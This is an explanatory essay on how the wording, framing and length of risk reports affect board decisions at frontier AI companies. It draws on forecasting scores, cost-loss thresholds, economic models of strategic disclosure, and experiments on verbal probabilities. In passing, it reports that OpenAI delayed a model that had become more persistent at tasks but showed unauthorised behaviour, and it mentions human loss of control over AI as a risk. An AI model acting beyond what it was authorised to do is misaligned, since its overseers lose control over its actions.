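# How the reporting of risk shapes board decisions at frontier AI companies

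## What boards decide about AI risk, and what a calibrated report is

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Each has a board of directors, which appoints and oversees the chief executive and is legally responsible for the company's direction. The risks these boards oversee range from data breaches to human extinction. Directors learn about almost all of these risks from papers and briefings rather than first hand. The people who prepare this material choose whether to express a risk in numbers or words, how much to write, and how urgent to sound. These choices can change what readers decide, but researchers have seldom studied directors, and have hardly studied directors of AI companies at all.

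### The board and its decisions

Management trains the models, signs the contracts and hires the staff. The board guides and checks management, and many of its members have their main job elsewhere. The OECD (2023), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, sets out the board's role in its *Principles of Corporate Governance*, which the G20 group of large economies endorsed. Under these principles, the board guides strategy, budgets and large investments, appoints and, if necessary, replaces the chief executive, and decides how much risk the company will accept in pursuit of its goals.

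Directors also owe a duty of care, which requires them to act "on a fully informed basis". In practice, they must satisfy themselves that the company's information systems are sound, but they aren't expected to rerun the tests. The OECD also wants the law to protect directors who decided diligently and on good information, even if the decision turns out badly. As a result, extensive documentation probably has some value to a director even if nobody absorbs it. OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual governing bodies, of the kind that the law review article *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* examines, but their directors depend on reports as much as other directors do.

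The most visible AI decision that can reach a board is whether to release a new model. At OpenAI, company leadership briefs a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee and the full board can delay a release until the company has dealt with their concerns. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) describes a rule that lets directors hold back a model even if the company's leaders consider it safe. The computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs the four-person committee, stressed in a Fortune interview (2025) that its work goes well beyond existential dangers. It covers both technology that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction and chatbots so badly designed that they harm people's mental health.

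A company can also postpone a model without giving it up. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more persistent in completing tasks. The company had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Jain spoke of keeping the model safe both during the company's own testing and when the public uses it. A company can use an unreleased model on its own code and research, where it can do damage before any customer has access. Whether to allow internal use is therefore a separate decision from whether to release.

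Boards also affect safety by approving budgets that give safety teams more or fewer people and computers. They can also remove the chief executive, as OpenAI's board briefly did with Sam Altman in November 2023.

### Two senses of calibration

A release either goes ahead or is delayed, but the evidence about its safety is a matter of degree. Getting that degree right is usually called calibration, a word people use for two different things.

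Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain after about seven in ten forecasts that give a 70% chance of rain. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulates 85 rain forecasts. Those that put the chance at 80% or more were badly calibrated, because it rained after only about half of them.

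A calibrated report leaves its reader as concerned, and as uncertain, as the evidence warrants. A report can contain an excellent forecast and still be badly calibrated, because the forecast is on page 90 or the covering letter overshadows it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) works on this problem by asking its authors to use "calibrated language". *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) ties seven phrases to ranges of probability, so that "very likely" always means 90% or more. To check whether a report was calibrated in this sense, someone has to ask its readers what they took from it, because whether the event happens will not show this.

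Forecasts do have a standard test, the Brier score. In its usual modern form, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, one takes the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and averages the squared differences:

Brier score = mean of (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's own figures are twice the modern ones because he summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain.) Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. In Brier's worked example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.095 on the modern scale. Someone who knew only that it rained on three of the ten days, and said 30% each time, would have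 scored 0.21.

### Why rare events defeat scoring

For disasters, ten forecasts are far too few. If a disaster has a true chance of 1% a year, the chance of getting through 20 years without it is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. Suppose one adviser tells the board every year that the risk is 1%, and another says 0.1%.

If the 20 years pass without a disaster, the first adviser's Brier score is 0.0001 and the second's is 0.000001. Both scores are very good, and the second adviser's is slightly better even though that adviser's estimate was wrong by a factor of ten. If the disaster happens once, the scores are 0.0491 and 0.0499, so the first adviser does better by less than a thousandth of a point. Twenty years without a disaster are also weak evidence about which adviser is right. They had a 98% chance of happening if the second adviser was right and an 82% chance if the first was, so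 they favour the second by only 1.2 to 1.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a different score for such cases: the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In the year of the disaster, the two advisers would score −4.6 and −6.9, a clear difference. An adviser who had said "zero" would score minus infinity, which no later forecasts could offset. But this score, too, barely separates the advisers unless the disaster happens.

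Scoring forecasts is also a poor way to catch exaggeration. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that it reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. For the honest forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

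A board can't tell whether a worried adviser or a relaxed one is right about catastrophe by checking who does better on easier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with its 2022 tournament, in which 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records) judged threats to humanity. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and accuracy on those 38 had no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would progress. Experts gave an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. These results give a board reason to be somewhat suspicious of small probabilities about AI.

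### The probability at which a precaution pays

The board still has to decide, and for that it only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the point at which the precaution is worth its cost, not the exact figure. Weather forecasters have long used such a rule for frost and icy roads, and Richardson derives a general form of it in *Predictability and economic value*.

Let p be the probability of the harm if the company takes no precaution, L the loss if the harm occurs, C the cost of the precaution, and r the share of the risk that the precaution removes. Without the precaution the expected loss is pL. With it, the company pays C for certain and still faces an expected loss of (1 − r)pL. The precaution is cheaper on average when

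C + (1 − r)pL < pL

Subtracting (1 − r)pL from both sides leaves C < rpL, and dividing by rL gives the decision threshold:

p* = C/(rL)

On average, the company does better to take the precaution if the probability of harm is above p*, and to accept the risk if it is below. Suppose delaying a model costs $200 million and the harm would cost $20 billion. If the delay removes the whole risk, p* is 200 million divided by 20 billion, or 1%. If the delay removes only half the risk, p* is 2%. If engineers have nothing useful to do during the delay, r is near zero, and almost no probability of harm is high enough to justify delaying.

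Thresholds this low are common. Richardson cites studies that put the cost-to-loss ratio at 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the same rule to deciding whether to review an answer before releasing it. If the chance of a fault is 30%, review is worthwhile at a cost of 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not at 40%.

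Directors can still disagree about how to apply the formula, because it minimises average expense over many decisions and a company may not survive its first $20 billion loss. Richardson notes that risk-averse users, probably the majority, will act at lower probabilities than the simple ratio implies. In 2025 work on severe events, Stephenson derives the variance of the total loss as well as its expected value, which gives such users a measure of how much the loss could vary.

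The other disagreement is about whose losses count. The $20 billion above is the company's own loss. If the same event would also do $2 trillion of damage to everyone else, and the board counts that, the threshold falls from 1% to about 0.01%. The OECD expects boards to deal fairly with affected communities, but doesn't quantify this. Two directors who disagree about a release may well agree on the probability p and differ on the loss L.

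Suppose the board paper says only that serious harm is "unlikely". On the IPCC's scale, that means anything from 0 to 33%, which is compatible with both releasing the model and delaying it, whether p* is 1% or 2%. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets the scale for US intelligence analysts and defines "unlikely" as 20 to 45%, so a director used to that scale would vote for delay. The lowest term on the ODNI scale, "almost no chance", covers 1 to 5%, which still straddles a threshold of 2%. The IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely", 0 to 1%, would settle both of the worked cases, but not the one with a threshold of 0.01%. An estimate of "between 0.5% and 4%" would not settle the decision either, but the directors would know that it was still open.

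### One board paper, written three ways

Suppose a company is about to release a model. Its safety team estimates a 1.5% chance that criminals will use the model in an attack that costs the company $20 billion, but believes the chance could be anywhere from 0.5% to 4%. A three-month delay would cost $200 million. The engineers disagree about whether the delay would remove half of the risk or nearly all of it, and if the 1.5% estimate is right, the decision depends on which of them is correct. Those sentences would make a decent calibrated report, but the same facts can also be presented to the board in other ways.

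One version of the board paper opens with "There is a 98.5% chance that the release will go ahead without a major attack." This is framing, a change in wording or format that alters decisions without altering the facts. The risk is the same as if the paper gave a 1.5% chance of a major attack, but a director may well come away calmer. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest giving both figures.

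In another, the paper reads: "We are weeks from handing criminals the most powerful weapon they have ever held, and if the board hesitates it will be too late." This is alarm, meaning reporting that raises fear or urgency whether or not the evidence warrants it. Alarm can be appropriate. If the team's estimate were 15%, an urgent paper might be the calibrated one. It becomes a problem when writers choose how urgent to sound in order to get attention. Karger and colleagues consider policy-makers who ignore any risk below a "noticeability threshold" of, say, 1%, which gives forecasters who want attention a motive to round up. They argue that it is better to educate the reader, because forecasters who inflate their forecasts lose credibility.

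The last version is 140 pages long and begins, "The company faces a variety of evolving risks which, individually or in combination, could adversely affect its operations." The 1.5% is in a note to an annex on page 112. Every statement in this version is true, but its fault is tedium, meaning length, repetition and stock wording that cause a reader to miss what matters. The ODNI standards are meant to prevent this by having analysts put the main message up front and avoid boilerplate language.

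### Catastrophic risks and speculative ones

The safety team in the invented paper had a number, but for some AI risks the number is in doubt. For these it helps to distinguish catastrophic risks, which would cause very large losses, from speculative ones, which have no record of past cases from which to estimate a probability. A large asteroid impact would be catastrophic but is hardly speculative, since scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. The risk that a new chatbot feature might upset users in a way nobody has seen before is speculative and perhaps minor. Human extinction through loss of control over AI is both catastrophic and speculative.

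Estimates of that last risk vary widely. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* cites the 2022 tournament, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less, and another quarter said 12% or more. The essay calls such figures guesses and argues that they should be kept out of public policy, though it allows that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A board would need to use them with care, because the experts' estimates fall on both sides of a 1% or 2% threshold, and because they concern humanity's fate over most of a century, whereas a board is deciding when to release one model.

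Choosing precautions seems to require judging how likely each danger is as well as how large, because precautions cost money and no company can afford all of them. Some people conclude that one should ignore probabilities and guard against anything ruinous. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), part of a long-running argument between the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the risk writer Nassim Taleb, questions whether anyone can do this without tacit probability judgments. However, the paper also says it is unclear how far training can improve anyone's judgment of rare, high-impact events.

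A calibrated report on a speculative risk may contain no single probability. Where nobody can measure the processes at work, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to describe the evidence, how far experts agree, and what the outcome depends on, without assigning a level of confidence. The ODNI standards also include the signs that would change the analysts' minds, which is a useful addition because the board can at least ask at its next meeting whether any of them has appeared.

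### The kinds of evidence

The evidence on whether reports like these change what boards do is patchy. Economic theory can explain why managers with jobs and bonuses at stake might tell a board less than they know, but not how often they do. Experiments can change one word or number and hold the rest fixed, so they provide the best evidence that wording causes decisions to change or that a new format improves them. However, their participants are seldom directors, and almost never directors deciding as a group. Field data on repeated warnings come from people with something real to lose, but in settings very different from a boardroom.

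Studies of boards examine the people who make the decisions, but boards meet in private, so researchers mostly depend on what directors are willing to tell them. Thousands of risk disclosures are public, so researchers can measure their length and how much stock wording they use. But companies write them for investors and with lawsuits in mind, so at best they loosely resemble the papers boards read. Inquiries and court cases after disasters can reconstruct who told the board what, and when, in more detail than any other source. However, they start from companies where things went wrong, so they leave out boards that read similar papers and were lucky. Evidence from the AI companies is the most directly relevant but also the most limited. It covers a few companies over a few years, and much of it comes from the companies themselves or from people who had fallen out with them.

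## Theory: why managers may tell a board less than they know

A chief executive who wants to release an AI model has a reason to make it sound ready. The directors know this and will discount what they hear. Economists have modeled such situations since the early 1980s as a game between a sender, who has information, and a receiver, who makes the decision. Both are rational and the receiver knows what the sender wants, but some of the information often fails to reach the receiver. How much is lost depends largely on whether the receiver can check the sender's claims.

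### Claims the board cannot check

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. An example is "In my judgement we need another two months." *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the sender's aims differ from the receiver's, the sender in effect reports only a range within which the truth lies.

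Suppose a model needs between 0 and 10 months of further safety work, and the board considers every length equally likely. Management knows the right figure but would always like to spend one month less. If the board believed exact figures, management would understate by a month. The board would then add a month to whatever it heard, management would take off two, and soon the board could learn nothing from the figures.

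Two rough messages do work: "short" for less than 7 months and "long" for more. If the board hears "short", it allows the average for that range, 3.5 months, and if it hears "long", it allows 8.5. When the model needs 6 months, management would like 5, so it says "short" because 5 is closer to 3.5 than to 8.5. When the model needs 8 months, management would like 7, so it says "long" because 7 is closer to 8.5. The cutoff is 7 months because management would then like 6, which is equally far from 3.5 and 8.5. Management tells the truth in every case, but the board can't distinguish a model that needs 2 months from one that needs 6.

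The number of messages depends on how far apart the two sides are. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in a working-paper version of *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, restate the formula. If g is the gap between the decisions the two sides prefer, as a fraction of the whole range, the largest number of distinct messages is the following figure, rounded up:

−½ + ½√(1 + 2/g)

A gap of one month in ten makes g equal to 0.1. The formula gives 1.8, so there are two messages. A gap of three days allows seven messages. With a gap of two and a half months or more, there is only one message, and the board learns nothing. Anything that narrows the gap, such as no longer tying managers' bonuses to release dates, makes more detailed reports believable.

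### Why a strict board may hear less

A chief executive also has to think about what else the board might do with the information. In the published version of their model, Adams and Ferreira (2007) start from the fact that boards both advise chief executives and monitor them. A board that knows more gives better advice, which the chief executive likes. But it also monitors more intensively, and may impose a project of its own. The chief executive dislikes that, partly because the two sides prefer different projects and partly because being in control is worth something in itself. In simplified form, the chief executive informs the board only if

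gain from better advice ≥ increase in the chance that the board takes over × cost of losing control

Suppose the chief executive values the board's advice at 2 and control at 50. If informing a friendly board raises the chance of losing control by 3 percentage points, the expected loss is 1.5, which is less than the advice is worth, so the chief executive talks. If informing a strict board raises it by 10 points, the expected loss is 5 and the chief executive keeps quiet. In the working paper, Adams and Ferreira derive a level of board independence above which the chief executive reveals nothing. A board willing to dismiss its chief executive, as OpenAI's was in November 2023, is strict in roughly this sense.

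Shareholders in the model may therefore prefer a less independent board. If directors are unlikely enough to learn the facts any other way, shareholders always choose a board that the chief executive will talk to. Most directors of AI companies are close to this position. However, the result assumes that the board exists to serve shareholders. If a release could mostly harm people other than shareholders, a friendly board might be very well informed and still approve it.

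One remedy is to have different people advise and monitor, as in countries where companies have separate management and supervisory boards. The chief executive can then speak freely to the advisers, because they are not the ones who might take control. Adams and Ferreira suggest that board committees can achieve some of this, and OpenAI's SSC could in principle do the monitoring. But monitors still need information, and the SSC gets its briefings from company leaders.

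Adams and Ferreira acknowledge that it would be hard to test how much managers tell their boards, though field data on who receives risk reports provide some indirect evidence.

### Choosing which test to run

A sender can also steer a decision while reporting every result honestly, by choosing what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can design an investigation that leads to convictions in 60% of cases, even though the judge knows how it is designed.

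The same thing can happen with a board. Suppose there are 900 models, 180 (20%) of which are unsafe. The board can't tell which, and it releases a model only if the chance that it is unsafe is 10% or less. Without a test, it would block all 900. Management picks a test that passes every safe model and 80 (44%) of the unsafe ones. Of the 800 models that pass, 10% are unsafe, so the board releases them all. Management needn't cheat to get this result, since a test that covers some dangers and omits others could have the same effect.

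The test passes 720 safe models and 80 unsafe ones. A model that passes therefore has exactly a 10% chance of being unsafe, so the board releases all 800. These 800 are 89% of all the models, and the 80 unsafe ones are 8.9%. Full disclosure would have led the board to release only the safe models, which are 80% of the total, so the extra releases that management gained are all unsafe models.

To find the best test for management in other cases, let μ be the share of models that are unsafe, t the highest chance the board will accept, and x the share of unsafe models that pass. Management wants x as high as possible, so it sets the chance that a passing model is unsafe equal to t:

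μx / (μx + 1 − μ) = t, which gives x = t(1 − μ) / (μ(1 − t))

With μ at 20% and t at 10%, x is 44%. If the board accepts only a 1% chance, x falls to 4%, and unsafe releases fall from 8.9% of all models to 0.8%. A strict limit therefore protects well against this kind of selection.

A rational board would go along with the 44% test because, at exactly 10%, releasing and blocking are equally good for it, and under the model's assumptions it then does what management wants. If it didn't, management could pass slightly fewer unsafe models. This also means that the test is worthless to the board, which would do just as well on average by blocking everything. The directors would benefit from a say in which tests the company runs, and they need it before the results come in.

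The argument assumes that the board knows how the test works and that management can't hide or alter the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is a reasonable approximation for drug trials, whose designs companies must register in advance, and for the studies that tobacco companies commission from third parties. An AI developer's safety framework may have a similar effect if it commits the company to particular tests. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication would gain the sender more, so 89% is the most management could achieve in this example.

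*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers an official report that its sponsor can sometimes replace with a message of its choice. Suppose management could sometimes turn a fail into a pass, and the board couldn't tell when this had happened. The board would still trust a pass if the official test were strict enough to compensate. But if management could change more than four in nine fails, even a perfect test would leave the chance that a passed model is unsafe above 10%, and the board would block every release. Managers who want releases therefore have their own reason to keep the testers independent.

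### Silence about facts the board can check

According to a well-known argument, managers can't gain by withholding facts. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a box that can hold 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may withhold the number but may not lie about it. If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, buyers assume the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best to reveal the number.

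In what economists call unravelling, the seller with the fullest box discloses how full it is first. The seller with the next fullest box is then the best of those still silent, so that seller discloses too, and so on. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, uses the term "extreme skepticism" for the attitude of buyers who assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out. A director could take the same attitude. If the company has tested whether its model helps people make biological weapons, and the board paper doesn't give the result, the director should assume that the result was bad. If every director did this, management would have no reason to leave the result out.

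This works only for facts that someone can verify. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. Similarly, someone could verify that "the model gave dangerous answers to 3 of 200 questions", but not that "our safeguards are robust". Milgrom adds that the listener must also be able to detect that the sender is holding something back.

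Unravelling can also fail when managers might know nothing. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives an equation for this case. Suppose safety scores run from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and there is a 50% chance that nobody has run the test. Managers with scores below about 41 then keep quiet, and the board rationally treats silence as a score of 41. If the chance that nobody has run the test is only 10%, the cut-off falls to 24. Boards can therefore make concealment harder by knowing which tests are due and when.

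Another obstacle is that disclosure may harm the company. Bertomeu and colleagues find that unravelling can still survive some harm if very bad outcomes are common enough, because silence then looks so bad that disclosing is the better choice. For AI companies, one such harm comes from competitors. In the model in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), a company that publicly warns of a dangerous capability also hints to its rival that it has made progress, and the rival may speed up. Companies with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often. A chief executive should have less to fear from a confidential board paper than from a public warning, unless they expect the paper to leak.

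Even a director who can check every fact may not have time to take them all in. Milgrom finds that when a buyer can absorb only a limited number of facts, the seller reports the most favourable ones. A rational buyer therefore assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported. Directors who get ten slides and fifteen minutes should probably assume the same about whatever the slides leave out.

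Real people tend not to be suspicious enough about what they haven't been told. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were too trusting unless they got repeated feedback. Directors who oversee catastrophic risks can hardly ever get such feedback, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

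### Senders who want a halt

Safety staff and outside campaigners have aims too. They may care about their budgets or reputations, or they may want more caution than the board would choose if it knew everything they know. The board can't take exact figures at face value from a safety team that always wants one month more than the board would choose, just as it can't from a management that always wants one month less.

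People who want a halt can also gain from choosing the test, but only if the board would otherwise go ahead. When 20% of models are unsafe and the board's limit is 10%, the board blocks every model by default, so people who want a halt would prefer no test. If only 5% are unsafe, or 50 models out of 1,000, the board would release them all by default. Safety staff could then choose a test that flags all 50 unsafe models and 450 safe ones, perhaps by counting any worrying answer as a failure. One in ten of the flagged models is unsafe, which is just enough for the board to halt them, assuming this time that it resolves ties in favour of a halt. The board halts 500 models, but with full information it would have halted 50.

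Stricter limits don't prevent this. If the board's limit is 1% and 0.5% of models are unsafe, the same method still halts half of all models. Alarmed staff can thus easily mislead a cautious board, even though management would find it hard to. That may be acceptable, since a board sets a low limit because it thinks a needless delay is far less harmful than a disaster. But delaying 495 safe models for every five unsafe ones would still do substantial harm.

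Staff may sincerely prefer a very sensitive test because they start from a high estimate of the risk. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study senders and receivers who start from different beliefs, which the basic model rules out. Such differences are realistic for AI, since experts' estimates of the chance of extinction vary widely.

Companies sometimes also stand to gain from raising alarm. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Ding notes that a safety warning can also advertise a technical advance, and cites OpenAI's chief executive, who called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

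A board that hears from both management and safety staff should miss less than one that hears from either alone, because one side often wants to report what the other wants to hide. This helps only if both sides have access to the same test results.

### What the models leave out

Kamenica (2019) explains that Bayesian persuasion theory is about decision-makers who understand how information is generated and respond to it rationally. Such a board would treat "a 98.5% chance of no major attack" and "a 1.5% chance of a major attack" as the same, give a number on page 112 as much weight as one on the first page, and ignore frightening language that adds no information. So these models can explain why a manager would leave something out, but they mostly can't explain the effects of framing, alarm or tedium. Milgrom's buyer with limited attention is a partial exception.

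Robertson changes one of these assumptions by making the judge in the prosecutor example loss-averse, meaning that the judge weighs losses more heavily than equal gains. The prosecutor can still benefit, but only if they know how loss-averse the judge is. A prosecutor who underestimates the judge's loss aversion persuades nobody. Managers who underestimate how nervous their directors are might likewise choose a test that is too lenient to reassure them.

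The models also treat the board as a single person and, mostly, the decision as a single event. Real directors disagree with one another, and they see the same chief executive every few months. If they catch the chief executive hiding something, they may be hard to persuade afterwards, which is a reason to expect more candour than the models predict.

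## Experiments on words, numbers and frames

A perfectly rational board would vote the same way whether a paper used "likely" or "65%", if it knew the writer meant the same thing by both. Researchers test whether real people do this by giving randomly chosen groups the same case in different wording.

### Numbers and the appetite for risk

National security officials, like directors, often decide on risky actions using reports written by others. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments with 407 of these officials, mostly senior US military officers on mid-career courses, and with 3,017 people recruited online. In one scenario, intelligence analysts believe that three American hostages are in a compound in Syria. Some participants read that it was "likely" that the hostages were there, "very likely" that soldiers could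 then rescue them alive, and "unlikely" that the raid would hurt civilians. Others read 65%, 80% and 35% instead. All participants rated their support for the raid and for waiting for more information on seven-point scales.

Among 199 officials at Air University, numbers lowered average support for the raid from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. The effect was weaker among 208 officials at the National War College, who also judged a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces against insurgents. Numbers lowered their support by only 0.10 points across all cases, which could easily be chance, but by 0.92 points in the version of the hostage case used at Air University. The online participants were in between, with a drop of 0.45 points.

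Intelligence agencies have often avoided numbers for fear that readers would mistake a guess for science and be emboldened by it. The experiment is good evidence against that fear, but weaker evidence that numbers make officials cautious in general. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the numbers led people to weigh the risks more carefully or simply discouraged them.

A more mundane explanation is that the two groups had different probabilities in mind. The researchers translated "unlikely" as 35% because that is the middle of its range on a seven-step scale, but they also cite an older review that found people typically took it to mean about 16%. Officials who read it that way were judging a raid with less than half the risk to civilians. If so, the officials who saw "unlikely" underestimated a danger that those who saw "35%" recognized. Either way, a manager who replaces "35%" with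 "unlikely" may well get more support for going ahead.

Writing in numbers can make forecasters overconfident. The War College officials also answered 35 factual and forecasting questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some gave percentages and others chose from seven phrases. Those who gave percentages had Brier scores 14% worse, mainly because their estimates were further from 50% than their knowledge justified. Their estimates were 26 percentage points from 50% on average, against 19 for those who used phrases. The 14% gap depends on the number assigned to each phrase, and two other conversions shrink it to 8% and 6%. Among the more accurate half of the officials, there was no reliable difference between the two formats. A board that asks its staff for numbers should therefore expect overconfidence from the weaker forecasters, though training may reduce it.

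### What rounding costs

A safety team could hide its overconfidence by reporting only broad categories, but it would also hide any more detailed knowledge it had. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, estimates how much information is lost this way, using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In the tournament, 1,832 volunteers answered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

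The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a category, as though the forecaster had used a phrase instead of a number, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. For example, with three levels of confidence, a forecast of 98% falls in the top third of the scale and becomes 83%. The table gives the loss of accuracy on the median question.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
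|---|---|---|
| Seven phrases on the ODNI scale | 0.9% worse | 1.7% worse |
| Seven equal categories | 1.2% worse | 10.2% worse |
| Three levels of confidence | 7.3% worse | 54.7% worse |
| Two categories, likely and unlikely | 22.1% worse | 141.7% worse |

Rounding reduces the accuracy of the best forecasters most, because they often give probabilities near 0 or 100% and are usually right to. If one of them says 98% and the event happens, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to "likely", or 75%, makes the error 0.0625, more than 150 times as large. For ordinary forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts into seven equal categories slightly improved the median score, probably because it removed some overconfidence.

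The losses from using seven phrases are small on average across the whole scale, but a board that oversees catastrophic risks mostly deals with probabilities near the bottom. The invented safety team put the chance of a $20 billion attack at 1.5%. On the ODNI scale this is "almost no chance", which has a midpoint of 3%. The lowest of seven equal categories has a midpoint of 7%, the lowest of three 17%, and the lower of two 25%. If the decision threshold is 2%, a director who knows the team's estimate will release the model, but one who assumes any of these midpoints will delay it.

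The study is a limited guide to AI risk. The volunteers made their forecasts 76 days, on average, before the question closed, and nobody knows whether people can make such fine distinctions about dangers decades away. The study also rests on the assumption that readers take a phrase to mean the middle of its range, which they often don't.

### How people read "likely" and "unlikely"

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. According to Friedman and colleagues, they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. *Words of estimative probability* describes a similar misunderstanding among intelligence analysts. Sherman Kent, a senior US analyst,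 had taken a "serious possibility" of an attack to mean about 65%, but when he asked colleagues what they had meant by it, their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

The best evidence on such phrases concerns climate reports. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois what probabilities they thought the IPCC's authors had in mind. The IPCC defines "very likely" as more than 90%, but a quarter of the volunteers put it below 70%. It defines "very unlikely" as less than 10%, but when the text gave no numbers, the median estimate was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". Some of the test sentences contained double negatives, which probably made them harder to interpret.

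The researchers then printed a range of probabilities beside each phrase for some volunteers. The median reading of "very unlikely" fell to 17%, much closer to the printed range but still above it. Across the four main phrases, the share of estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%.

The pattern holds well beyond Illinois. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports on 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages, and *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) puts the number of valid responses at almost 11,000. In every sample, people read the statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and printed numbers reduced this error. A board that reads this way would worry too much about dangers its experts call "very unlikely" and too little about those they call "very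 likely".

Where the numbers appear also matters. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and measured how much each person's range for a phrase overlapped with the official one. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1 to 15% and the official range is 5 to 20%, the two ranges share 10 points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53%. Average overlap was 32% with no numbers and 66% with the range in brackets after the phrase. A link to a table of definitions, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the phrase, helped little. In an earlier climate survey that Wintle and colleagues describe, participants opened the linked table only about one time in eight. Busy directors probably don't turn to a glossary at the back of a board pack much more often.

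Another remedy is to define phrases by the way people already use them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues built a list of such definitions from Americans' answers and tested it on answers from Britain and Australia. About a quarter of the British and Australian interpretations matched the IPCC's definitions, while 40 to 50% matched the new ones. They built a second list from the answers of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts. Interpretations by 27 British analysts fell within its ranges 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the official American list and 56% for the British one. That sample is very small, but it suggests that professionals also misread official phrases, including their own country's.

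These lists work partly by making the phrases broader. In the new climate list, "very unlikely" covers 0 to 15%, so more people agree with it, but a board can't tell from it whether a risk is above or below 1%.

Surgeons have a similar problem, because the complications they warn patients about are mostly improbable, but some are much less probable than others. Harris, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks*, asked 49 British ear, nose and throat surgeons which expressions they used. The surgeons listed 84, of which 56 came from only one surgeon each. Members of the public read the most common expressions as meaning higher probabilities than the surgeons did, and when asked for their own words, they couldn't think of enough to distinguish ten probabilities, most of them small. Harris and colleagues conclude that people should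 not rely on words to communicate risks that are all low but differ greatly. This applies to AI risks, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% can determine whether a company releases a model. Official definitions also conflict. The invented team's 1.5% would be "very unlikely" on the IPCC scale, but a drug side effect with the same probability is "common" under European Union guidance.

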